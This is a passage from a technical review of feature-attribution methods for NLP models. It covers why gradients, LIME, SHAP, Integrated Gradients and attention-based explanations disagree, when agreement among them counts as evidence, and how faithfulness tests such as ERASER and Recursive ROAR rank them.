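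The counterpart to region size in text is the number of words removed at once. In the three-word review, removing either "superb" or "brilliant" alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the score by 1. Schlegel and Hänsch also cite 2025 work by Pihlgren and Främling suggesting that the way a method divides and samples an image can affect the explanation more than the formula that turns the results into scores. If the same is true of text, some of the disagreement a study reports between methods may come from their default settings.

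### Different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, bring eight methods into one framework. Each method replaces the model f with a linear function g that imitates it near the input x₀:

g* = the linear g that minimises the average loss between f and g over a neighbourhood of x₀

The methods differ only in the neighbourhood and in the loss, which compares either the outputs of f and g or their slopes:

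| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss compares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random changes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad (a gradient averaged over noisy inputs) | Larger random changes | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Larger random changes | Outputs |
| Input times gradient | The input scaled down very slightly | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | The input scaled by every factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
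| Leave-one-out | Masks that single out one feature at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random masks, mostly close to the full input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Random masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |

DeepLIFT does not fit the framework.

In the three-word example, the gradient and leave-one-out scores correspond to a linear function that always gives the praise words 1 point in total. The Shapley values and Integrated Gradients correspond to one that gives 0.5 for each praise word present:

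| Praise words present | Model | Gradient and leave-one-out | Shapley and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One approximation is accurate close to the review but fails on the empty text, while the other is accurate for both the review and the empty text but wrong in between. No linear function fits all three rows, and even the best one is off by 0.25 on at least one of them.

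Han and colleagues generalise this in their no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss, over all inputs, that a linear function can achieve when approximating the model. However well an explanation fits the model in one neighbourhood, its loss is at least d in some other neighbourhood. d is zero only if the model is itself linear.

By the definition of d, every linear function has a loss of at least d at some input, so a neighbourhood containing that input is enough to prove the theorem. The theorem therefore does not establish that any two of the eight methods disagree, or by how much. The neighbourhood may consist of inputs that nobody cares about, such as strings of words that never occur. In practice, the theorem implies that searching for the best explanation makes no sense until someone has specified which changes to the input matter.

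The eight methods disagree even on a linear model. For f = w · x, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the weights w, while the other five return each weight multiplied by its input. With f = 3x₁ + x₂ at the point (0.1, 1), the gradient scores are 3 and 1, but input times gradient gives 0.3 and 1. The ranking reverses because the gradient measures the effect of a unit change in each input, while input times gradient measures the contribution of the input's current value.

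Han and colleagues found the corresponding groups in experiments on tables of health and credit data. For a neural network that predicts life expectancy, the gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar explanations, while LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient formed a second group. The second group was better at finding unimportant features when the researchers replaced features with zero, and the first was better when the researchers added small amounts of noise. These data had only 20 to 24 numerical features, so the experiments do not show that the same groups would form for text. In Neely and colleagues' DistilBERT results, LIME and Integrated Gradients agreed only weakly, although both belong to the second group.

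### Interactions between words

An interaction occurs when the effect of one word depends on another. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show how much of the disagreement comes from the way methods assign interactions to single features. When the variables are either 0 or 1, the capped part of the example is the same as

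x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

Each praise word has an effect of 1 by itself, and the pair has an interaction of −1 because the second word is superfluous. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish three ways of scoring a feature:

- The pure effect ignores interactions. It is the change when the feature joins an empty input, here 1.
- The partial effect divides each interaction equally among the features involved. This is the Shapley value, here 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.
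- The full effect counts every interaction completely. This is leave-one-out, here 1 − 1 = 0.

Without interactions, and with the same definition of absence, all three are equal. With interactions, none of them alone describes how the words combine. The following models all score 1 with both words and 0 with neither, and the table gives the score of either word:

| Model | Pure effect | Shapley value | Leave-one-out |
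|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough: min(1, x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each word adds half: 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both words are necessary: x₁x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The Shapley values are the same for all three models. Leave-one-out distinguishes them, but only because both words are present and there are just two. With three redundant words, removing any one or two would still change nothing. Disagreement between the columns therefore reveals an interaction that a single method would miss.

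Fumagalli and colleagues also tested a sentiment model on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". On a scale from −1 to 1, the model scored it 0.81, compared with 0.54 for the baseline. The word "but" had a negative pure effect, which means it lowered the score by itself. Its partial and full effects were positive because they also count its strong interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable". Those interactions were positive presumably because "but" signals that the second half of the sentence overrides the first. The model, the sentence and the way of hiding words were the same for all three effects, so only the treatment of interactions can explain the change of sign.

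### Correlated words

Methods can also disagree when features do not interact in the model, if those features occur together in the data. Suppose half of all reviews contain both "funny" and "hilarious", the rest contain neither, and the model's output does not depend on "hilarious". A Shapley method requires a choice about what to assume for a hidden word.

With marginal masking, the method draws the hidden words from other reviews without regard to the visible ones. "Hilarious" then gets 0 and "funny" gets 0.2, which is its 0.4 points minus their average over all reviews. With conditional masking, the method uses only reviews that match the visible words. A visible "hilarious" then implies that "funny" is present, so whichever word is revealed first raises the expected score by 0.2, and each word gets half of that, 0.1. Conditional leave-one-out gives both words 0, because the remaining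 word always implies the missing one.

Fumagalli and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation with four features, one of which had no effect on the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, the pure effects under conditional masking were equally high for all four features, including the irrelevant one, and the full effects were small.

Marginal masking is better for finding out which words the model's formula uses, since it never credits a word that the model ignores. But it tests the model on texts that do not occur in the data, such as reviews with "hilarious" but not "funny", and a real model may behave erratically on them. Conditional masking avoids such texts, but it credits words for the information they carry about other words.

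Interactions and masking do not explain all the disagreement among attribution methods. LIME fits only partly into Fumagalli and colleagues' scheme, and gradients only roughly estimate the effects in it. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless treats interactions and masking as the only sources of disagreement.

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated (collinearity), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof uses the fact that different models can perform about equally well. If one copy of a classifier relies on "funny" and a retrained copy relies on "hilarious", a faithful ranking has to change between them. The theorem is about stability across models, so it does not explain why two methods disagree about a single trained model.

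### What the theorem on complete and linear methods proves

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved the best-known negative result in this area, which concerns methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and the model's average output over the baseline. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP.

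A user wants to learn from the scores how the model behaves when one feature changes slightly, for example whether the output rises or falls. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two possible behaviours. Specificity is the probability of a correct answer for the least favourable model with one behaviour, and sensitivity is the same probability for the other. For every test that uses only the scores of a complete and linear method,

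specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss also reaches 1, so no such test has a better guarantee than guessing.

Consider two models with a single feature, A(x) = x and B(x) = min(4x, 3 − 2x), with the input at 1 and the baseline at 0. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models. But near the input, A rises and B falls. If the feature were an applicant's income and the output the chance of a loan, a slightly higher income would help the applicant under A and hurt under B, despite the identical scores. The general proof works the same way, keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changing it elsewhere to produce any desired score.

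The theorem assumes that the class of models is flexible enough to behave this way, as most neural networks are, and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes continuous inputs, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values.

Later summaries overstate the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. Sarpong and Commey write that it shows no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable. But Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's requirements, and the theorem does not compare methods with each other. For A and B, all complete methods give the same score, and that score still does not show whether the curve is rising or falling.

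The theorem does not apply to every attribution method. The gradient is not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it correctly detects whether a feature matters if the change is small enough. The theorem also has little bearing on whether a word's presence matters compared with its absence, because a word is either present or absent and the baseline is the alternative the user has in mind. Shapley values are still limited in that case, since a value of 0.5 in the table of three word models is compatible with leave-one-out scores of 0, 0.5 and 1.

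The guarantee covers the least favourable model, so a complete and linear method could still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with neural networks on eight datasets of tables and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing when used to infer whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables, but not on images. The weakness therefore appears in practice on these tasks, although the experiments did not include text.

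*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations tell a user nothing new about a model if the user can assume little about it beforehand, but become informative if the user knows that the model is simple or robust. In the example with A and B, a user who knew that the curve was a straight line could infer from the score of 1 that it was rising.

### Attention flow as a Shapley value

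Shapley values are well regarded because, for a given game, they are the only scores that satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that attention flow, which treats attention weights as pipe capacities, shares this advantage. In their game, the players are the tokens in one layer, and a group's payoff is the total flow through its tokens. They compute the maximum flow once, for the whole network, so blocking a token removes exactly that token's own flow, whichever other tokens are present. Each token's flow is therefore its Shapley value.

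Any list of scores, including unequal raw attention weights, gives the Shapley values of the game in which a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that unequal raw attention weights cannot be Shapley values of any game, but their proof considers only payoffs that count the attention among the players.

Computing the flow only once also causes a problem. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Attention Flows for General Transformers* that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further on. In their example, a third node gives 0.5 attention to each of two tokens but can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone could use all of that capacity, so what one adds depends on whether the other is already there. The "superb" and "brilliant" example has the same structure, with values twice as large. Recomputing the flow for every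 group of tokens gives each token a Shapley value of 0.25, but a single run of the algorithm might give 0.5 to one and 0 to the other.

*Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) shows that a network can have infinitely many maximum flows, and that this is common in practice. The original scores are therefore not well defined, because they depend on which solution the software finds. The paper adds a penalty that leaves exactly one solution and proves that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Metzger and colleagues instead compute a separate maximum flow for each token. Both methods still define a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows, and Metzger and colleagues call their own proof trivial.

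The weak correlation that Neely and colleagues found between attention flow and the SHAP methods on DistilBERT is consistent with the proofs, because the games have different payoffs. SHAP methods divide up the model's output for a particular label, while the original attention flow divides up the capacity of the attention network, which is the same whether the label being explained is "positive" or "negative".

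## When agreement between methods counts as evidence

Two methods that divide up different quantities can disagree without either being wrong. Agreement and disagreement can still be evidence, but only under certain assumptions. Researchers have drawn three conclusions from weak correlations, and each needs a different assumption:

| Conclusion | What it assumes | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
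| Attention explains poorly because it disagrees with a trusted reference | The reference is accurate | Researchers who grade attention by its correlation with gradient scores, such as Abnar and Zuidema |
| Attention explains poorly because it is the outlier among methods that otherwise agree | The methods have the same target and make unrelated errors | Jain and Wallace |
| Whenever two methods disagree, at least one is wrong | Each prediction has one correct ranking of its tokens | Jukić and colleagues |

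### Disagreement with a trusted reference

In *Order in the Court*, Neely and colleagues accept rank correlation as a test of quality only when researchers know the correct ranking. Errors in any other reference ranking limit what a weak correlation can show.

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.2 between attention and a reference means that the two rankings order 40 of every 100 pairs of tokens differently. If the reference is right about every pair, attention is wrong about those 40. If the reference is wrong about 10 pairs, attention is wrong about 30 to 50, depending on how far their errors overlap. If the reference is wrong about 30, the range for attention is 10 to 70, so attention could be much better than the reference or worse than chance. Nobody knows the reference's error rate when the reference is gradient scores on ordinary text, because the correct ranking is unknown.

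Leave-one-out scores are an exception when the question is how much the output changes if a single word is removed, because they answer it correctly by definition. The 2019 results therefore show, without further assumptions, that an LSTM's attention weights are a poor guide to the effects of single deletions. On IMDB, where tau was about 0.3, attention ranked roughly 35 of every 100 word pairs in the wrong order. This finding is much narrower than the claim that "attention is not explanation", but it matters to anyone who uses a heat map to predict what deleting a word would do.

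### Does each prediction have one correct ranking?

Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model "can only have a single feature importance ranking for its decision". If so, when two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful.

The best argument for this view is that a trained network is a fixed calculation. Once the weights and the text are given, two contradictory statements about the calculation cannot both be true. If there is one correct ranking, weak correlations between methods are also serious. On DistilBERT, the attribution methods had a mean tau of 0.11 with one another, so two of them typically order about 44 of every 100 pairs differently. One of the two must be wrong about each of those pairs, so at least one method is wrong about 22 or more, even if the methods' errors are related.

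Disagreement between two methods does not show which one is wrong, so it cannot count against attention in particular. Both methods can be right if their rankings measure different things, as the Shapley and leave-one-out rankings of the three-word review do.

Neely and colleagues suggest that a model's behaviour may have "many equally faithful compressions". This is plausible because an attribution has only one score per token, while the model has a separate output for every subset of the tokens. Two methods can leave out different information and still be accurate about what they keep.

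Requiring the ranking to be faithful is also not enough, because common criteria for faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show this in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* and argue that the usual definition of faithfulness leaves open which comparisons count and how to combine them.

For example, suppose one explanation of the three-word review highlights only "superb" and another only "funny". One criterion, sufficiency, measures how much of the model's score the highlighted words preserve by themselves. "Superb" keeps 1 of the 1.4 points, while "funny" keeps 0.4. Another criterion, comprehensiveness, measures how much the score falls when the highlighted words are removed. Removing "superb" changes nothing, while removing "funny" lowers the score by 0.4. The first explanation is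 therefore better by sufficiency and the second by comprehensiveness, even though both measurements are correct.

Shanklin and colleagues think the purpose of an explanation can narrow the choice of criterion, though not always to a single one. They examine the notices in which US lenders must give their main reasons for refusing credit, and find that this setting justifies some choices in a bank's proposed procedure but leaves others open.

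The premise of Jukić and colleagues is therefore reasonable only once the question is precise. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP address the same precise question if padding is their only baseline. Their mean tau on DistilBERT is 0.48, which means they order 26 of every 100 pairs differently on average, so at least one of them is wrong about 13 or more of those 26.

Jukić and colleagues acknowledge that treating agreement as a good sign means assuming most methods are close to the truth, which they cannot verify. They still think that agreement adds credibility when researchers combine it with other tests.

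### Attention as the outlier

In its strongest form, Jain and Wallace's argument is that gradient and leave-one-out scores are calculated differently, yet they agree with each other and disagree with attention on one dataset after another. If attention were right, the other two would have to be wrong in similar ways, which would be unlikely if their errors were unrelated. This argument doesn't require a perfect reference, or that every disagreement be an error.

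"Attention is not Explanation" suggests that agreement reflects something real about the model. In tweets about drug side effects and in diabetes records, a few words strongly indicate the positive class, and the paper reports that attention agrees better with the other measures there. In the diabetes records, shuffling the attention weights also changes positive predictions much more than negative ones. But the paper's figures only partly support this. For diabetes, Kendall's tau between attention and gradient scores is 0.38 for positive records and 0.47 for negative ones, the reverse of what one would expect.

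Similar reasoning is still common. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual system for comparing explanations, treats agreement among TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME as stronger evidence that a result is not a quirk of one technique, but not as proof that the result is correct.

Nutrition researchers have a formula for this kind of inference. They cannot directly observe what people habitually eat, so they compare a questionnaire, interviews about the previous day's food and a biological marker, such as the level of a nutrient in the blood. Yokota, Miyazaki and Ito (2010), in *Applying the triads method in the validation of dietary intake using biomarkers*, describe how the method of triads uses the correlations between these three measures to estimate how well each one correlates with true intake. The formula comes from factor analysis, a statistical technique common in psychology. *Fast and Three-rious*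 (2020) uses a version of it in machine learning to estimate how accurate several sources of labels are when the correct labels are unknown.

The method assumes that each measure is a linear function of the truth T plus an error, and that the errors are unrelated. Two measures can then correlate only because both track T:

r(AB) = r(AT) · r(BT)

The same holds for A with C and for B with C. Multiplying r(AB) by r(AC) and dividing by r(BC) leaves the square of r(AT), so

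r(AT) = √( r(AB) · r(AC) / r(BC) )

In Neely and colleagues' results for the BiLSTM on IMDb, attention has a tau of 0.20 with LIME and 0.22 with Integrated Gradients, which have a tau of 0.65 with each other. This gives attention an estimated correlation with the truth of √(0.20 × 0.22 / 0.65), or 0.26. The table gives the estimates for all three methods, with rollout as the attention-based method on DistilBERT:

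| Model and dataset | Attention | LIME | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| DistilBERT, IMDb | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 0.16 | 0.87 | 0.33 |

These numbers illustrate the inference and don't measure faithfulness. The calculation treats an average tau as if it were an ordinary correlation, and "the truth" here means whatever the three methods have in common.

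On the BiLSTM, the estimates support Jain and Wallace's suspicion. On DistilBERT, the same reasoning implies that rollout is the best of the three on IMDb, even though its correlations with the other two are slightly lower than those of attention on the BiLSTM. Rollout ranks first only because the tau between LIME and Integrated Gradients has dropped to about 0.1. On SST-2, rollout ranks last and LIME moves from last place to first. Both datasets consist of film reviews, so the quality of the methods is unlikely to change this much between them.

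The formula can also give correlations above 1, which are impossible and which statisticians call Heywood cases. For rollout, LIME and DeepLIFT on the Quora questions, it gives rollout a correlation of 3.39 with the truth. Yokota and colleagues mention a nutrition study that got 1.66 for vitamin B12, and they give chance and violated assumptions as the main causes of Heywood cases. Chance is unlikely to explain the Quora result, because each average covers 1,500 explanations. Rollout has a tau of 0.16 with LIME and 0.23 with DeepLIFT, but those two have a tau of only 0.003 with each other. Rollout apparently shares one thing with LIME and another with DeepLIFT, so the three do not have a single common target.

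Even if the assumptions held, small correlations would make the estimates unreliable. The bound on the estimation error in *Fast and Three-rious* includes the factor 1/a⁵, where a is the lowest accuracy among the sources. Halving a makes this factor 32 times larger.

### Methods that share their machinery

Two methods that use nearly the same calculation will agree whether or not the calculation measures importance. On DistilBERT for IMDb, replacing LIME with Grad-SHAP in the triad has a large effect:

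| Third method | Rollout | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Grad-SHAP | 0.22 | 0.84 |

The explanations from rollout and Integrated Gradients do not change between the two rows. Integrated Gradients looks much more accurate in the second row only because the comparison now includes a closely related method.

If B and C always give identical scores, r(BC) is 1 and r(AB) equals r(AC), so the formula gives B a correlation of 1 with the truth, whatever B measures. DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP come close to this on Jukić and colleagues' BiLSTM, where their tau is 1.

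The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, call agreement between very similar methods reliability and reserve the term validity for agreement between very different ones. They describe a 1937 animal experiment in which hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as highly as repeated wheel measurements of the same drive. Hunger measured with the wheel and hunger measured with an obstruction box correlated at only 0.48. The wheel scores depended heavily on the apparatus as well as the drive.

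By this standard, the tau of 0.65 between LIME and Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM is better evidence than the 0.94 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP, because LIME hides words while the other two average gradients. Counting the methods in *XALIGN* overstates how independent they are, since TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP are both designed to compute Shapley values and KernelSHAP is a special case of LIME. Jain and Wallace's two reference measures are partly independent, since they estimate the same effect with different calculations.

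Shared errors can also make a good method look like the outlier. *Validity of the Diet Quality Questionnaire Compared with Observed Intake* (Uyar, Brouwer and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 281 adults in Rwanda. Observers followed participants from 6 a.m. to 8 p.m. and weighed what they ate. The next day, participants completed a questionnaire and a recall interview. For a score based on foods linked to disease risk, the method of triads produced validity coefficients of 0.98 for the interview, 0.66 for the questionnaire and only 0.59 for the weighed record.

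A diet interview and a food questionnaire can agree with each other more than either agrees with a weighed record of the same meals. The weighed record is still probably more accurate, since the interview and the questionnaire both depend on memory and are likely to miss the same forgotten foods. Attention could likewise be more accurate than attribution methods that agree with each other but not with it, although the correlations don't show that it is.

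### Methods that share an error

Methods can also make the same mistake even when their calculations differ. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Feature salience* with image classifiers that distinguish cats from dogs. They prepared three sets of training images. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, which made it a useful clue. In the second, half the dogs and half the cats had the watermark, so it carried no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks.

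The models trained on the first set did learn to use the clue. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar images but fell to 0.79 on images where the watermark carried no information. Models trained on the second set scored 0.89 on both.

Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods to the same test images with and without the watermark. The methods were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and Deconvolution, which projects a network's activity back onto the image. They compared the average importance given to pixels in the watermark with the average across the whole image.

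This ratio was around 2 for every method when a watermark was present and around 1 when it was absent. The pattern was the same for all three kinds of model, including those trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether the model was trained with an informative or an uninformative watermark explained at most 3%. An edge-detection filter, which does not use the model, also highlighted the watermark.

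A developer who compared the five methods would have found that they all highlighted the watermark, and might have concluded that the model had learned to use it as a clue. That conclusion would have been correct for the first set of models and wrong for the other two. Comparing more methods on one model would not have revealed the mistake. The researchers could see it only because they compared explanations of models they knew to be different, much as Campbell and Fiske recommend varying what is measured as well as the method.

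The agreement also depended on how the software stored colours. Clark and colleagues inverted the encoding so that dark pixels had large values and bright ones had small values. The pictures were unchanged, and the classifiers were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP, one version of relevance propagation and, for two of the three kinds of model, Integrated Gradients now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Deconvolution and the other version of relevance propagation still gave it more.

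This is strong evidence that attribution methods can agree for reasons unrelated to what a model has learned. However, the study tested one type of image network, used the methods' default settings, and compared the average importance of one area, not the ranking of every pixel. It also took absolute values, so it could not detect whether the watermark pushed different models towards different labels. Text has no bright pixels, but a similar error is possible because Integrated Gradients and input times gradient both multiply by the embedding or its distance from the baseline. Both could therefore favour tokens with unusually large embeddings, though the image study does not show whether they do.

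### What remains of the case against attention

Agreement between methods that work differently is some evidence that their rankings are correct, if the methods address the same question and researchers have looked for shared errors. Neely and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that, without a known correct ranking, correlation only shows whether two rankings are similar. But a weak correlation by itself does not show which method is at fault, or whether either is.

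The outlier argument therefore still has some support for the BiLSTM on film reviews, where LIME and Integrated Gradients agree with each other but not with attention, although this contrast may depend on settings that differed between studies. The argument does not apply to DistilBERT, because the attribution methods do not agree with one another enough for rollout to be an outlier.

The counter-argument weakens the case against attention but is not evidence that attention works as an explanation. Rollout's correlations with LIME and Integrated Gradients on DistilBERT are still weak. Other methods would fail the same test, but that does not mean rollout would pass a better one. Bastings and Filippova also object that attention weights describe only one point in the middle of the computation, and this objection does not depend on the correlations.

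## Testing explanation methods without comparing them to each other

A better test compares an explanation with what the model does. Most researchers who have tried this remove the words that a method ranks highest and measure how much the output changes. Others add words to the training data that determine the label, so they know in advance which words should rank first. Attention has ranked last in some of these tests and first in others.

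### Removing the highest-ranked words

Jain and Wallace later helped to build a benchmark for tests of this kind. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, used it to score token rankings on seven English datasets. Let m be the model's probability for its original label, x the full text and r the highest-ranked tokens. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are then drops in that probability:

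comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because sufficiency here measures a loss. DeYoung and colleagues average both scores over several cutoffs, from the top 1% of tokens to the top 50%.

The table gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for the five datasets on which the text passes through BERT, then an LSTM, and then a single attention step. BERT is the larger model from which DistilBERT was distilled.

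| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 0.13 / 0.10 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.06 / 0.33 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.12 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.21 / −0.08 | 0.03 / 0.08 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.08 / 0.22 | 0.12 / 0.23 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.07 / 0.22 |
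| e-SNLI | 0.11 / 0.58 | 0.18 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.08 / 0.49 |

Attention has the worst comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven datasets, and it is hardly better than random scores except on movie reviews. On sufficiency, it beats the gradient on five datasets, usually by a small margin. Attention also matches the passages that people marked as evidence better than the other methods do on five datasets. DeYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that attention can be plausible without being faithful. They suspect that the layers below the attention step mix the words together, as Jain and Wallace argued.

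The violation test of Liu and colleagues also removes words, but it checks only the direction of the resulting change. Raw attention did worst of the nine methods they tested. They argue that measures like comprehensiveness cannot detect a wrong sign, so an explanation can score well on them even if it presents a word that counted against the label as a reason for it.

### Removing attention weights

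Serrano and Smith avoided the mixing problem by removing attention weights instead of words. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1, and continued down the ranking until the predicted label changed. A ranking is better if it takes fewer removals to change the label.

They first removed single weights in models that attend to whole sentences. In 8% to 12% of texts, depending on the dataset, removing the highest weight changed the label and removing a random one did not. In 84% to 90%, neither removal changed the label. The top-weighted sentence may still have been relevant in these texts, because a document often contains several sentences that support the same label.

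Serrano and Smith compared attention with a ranking by gradient over longer sequences of removals. In every model with an encoder (layers that mix information between words before the attention step), texts where removing in gradient order changed the label sooner outnumbered texts where removing in attention order did by at least 1.6 to 1.

The gradient has a built-in advantage in this test because Serrano and Smith took it with respect to each attention weight, so it estimates the effect of changing the weights, which is what the test does. An attention weight measures how much of a hidden state enters the average, but not whether that state pushes the prediction towards one label or another. The result is good evidence that the weights alone are an incomplete guide to the hidden states, but it doesn't show how well gradients with respect to words would do.

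The number of removals needed to change a label also depended on the encoder. It was highest with an LSTM-like network that read the whole text, lower with an encoder that mixed each word only with its close neighbours, and lowest with no encoder. This fits the view that recurrent networks spread the evidence over many positions.

### Retraining after every removal

Removing words can leave a text unlike anything in the training data. The model's confidence may then fall because the text is strange, not because it lost important evidence.

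Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, tested importance measures by retraining. They masked the 10% of tokens with the highest importance scores in every text, trained a new model on the masked texts and measured its performance. If the masked tokens were important, the new model should do worse than one trained on texts with random tokens masked.

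Redundant words complicate this test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a new model can still learn from "liked" after "great" has gone. Madsen and colleagues therefore recalculate the scores with each new model before masking the next 10%, so a faithful method should pick out "liked" next. They call the procedure Recursive ROAR, after an earlier test for images named "remove and retrain", and summarise the results as

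score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the floor)

Each curve plots performance against the share of masked tokens, and the floor is performance with every token masked. A score of 0 means the method does no better than random masking.

Madsen and colleagues used the same kind of LSTM and eight of the same datasets as Jain and Wallace. The table gives Madsen and colleagues' scores in percent, and the last column gives Jain and Wallace's tau between attention and gradient scores.

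| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated Gradients | 2019 tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.42–0.43 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 | 0.38–0.47 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 | 0.37 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 | 0.38–0.40 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 | 0.36–0.42 |
| bAbI 1 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 | 0.23 |
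| bAbI 2 | 75.4 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 | 0.17 |
| bAbI 3 | 77.7 | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 | 0.30 |

Attention has the highest score on five of the eight datasets, but only its lead on SNLI is larger than the uncertainty from retraining. On SST it scores clearly lower than input times gradient and Integrated Gradients.

These results are the most direct evidence against treating Jain and Wallace's weak correlations as a sign of unfaithfulness. On bAbI 2, attention and gradient scores had a tau of only 0.17, yet attention and input times gradient both score around 70 for faithfulness. On SST, the tau was more than twice as high, but attention scores much lower. Tau can be low even when both methods are faithful, because they can rank the same few decisive words near the top and order the rest differently. Madsen and colleagues found that performance usually fell most within the first 10% or 20% of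 masking, which fits this explanation.

The test may favour attention slightly. Madsen and colleagues calculate the gradient-based scores for the correct label, so the masking can reveal that label. If a method masks "bad" in negative reviews but not in positive ones, a new model can learn that a visible "bad" means "positive". Attention weights do not depend on the correct label, so masking based on them cannot reveal it in this way. Such leaks may have contributed to the negative scores on SNLI, but they do not fully explain them, because on RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT, input times gradient scored 41.0 on the same dataset and Integrated Gradients scored 56.7.

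Madsen and colleagues did not test attention on RoBERTa because there is no agreed way to turn a transformer's attention into one score per token. The test also requires retraining, so it evaluates a type of model on a task rather than the particular model a developer wants to explain.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes including partly masked texts in a model's training so that such texts are no longer unusual for it. A researcher can then mask tokens step by step and recalculate the scores, as in Recursive ROAR, but with one fixed model.

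### Attention in Llama and Mistral

Huang and Chan tested eight methods and random scores on two larger models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their attention-based explanation was the raw attention in the last layer. They built on an earlier test that treats each token's score, between 0 and 1, as the probability of keeping that token. If the tokens kept at random with these probabilities preserve the model's output, the scores do well on sufficiency.

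The earlier test had a serious flaw. On IMDb reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while attention kept 17 and the gradient-based baselines 18 to 21. Random scores therefore did better on sufficiency (0.132) than attention (0.052) or those baselines (0.086 to 0.089), simply because they left more of the review in place. Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, which they choose so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the m tokens:

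(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

They repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95.

With this correction, attention's average score ranks between fourth and seventh of nine, depending on the model and measure. It falls below random scores once, on comprehensiveness for one of the models, because of a single dataset, BoolQ. On this set of yes-or-no questions, attention scores 1.57 and most gradient-based methods score about 2.2. Averaged over the other four datasets, attention would rank second of nine, almost level with first.

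Last-layer attention is therefore a middling explanation of these models, though the differences between methods are mostly small. Most methods beat random scores on sufficiency only when more than half the tokens are kept. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a learned combination of attention heads would do considerably better than a single layer.

### Five diagnostic properties

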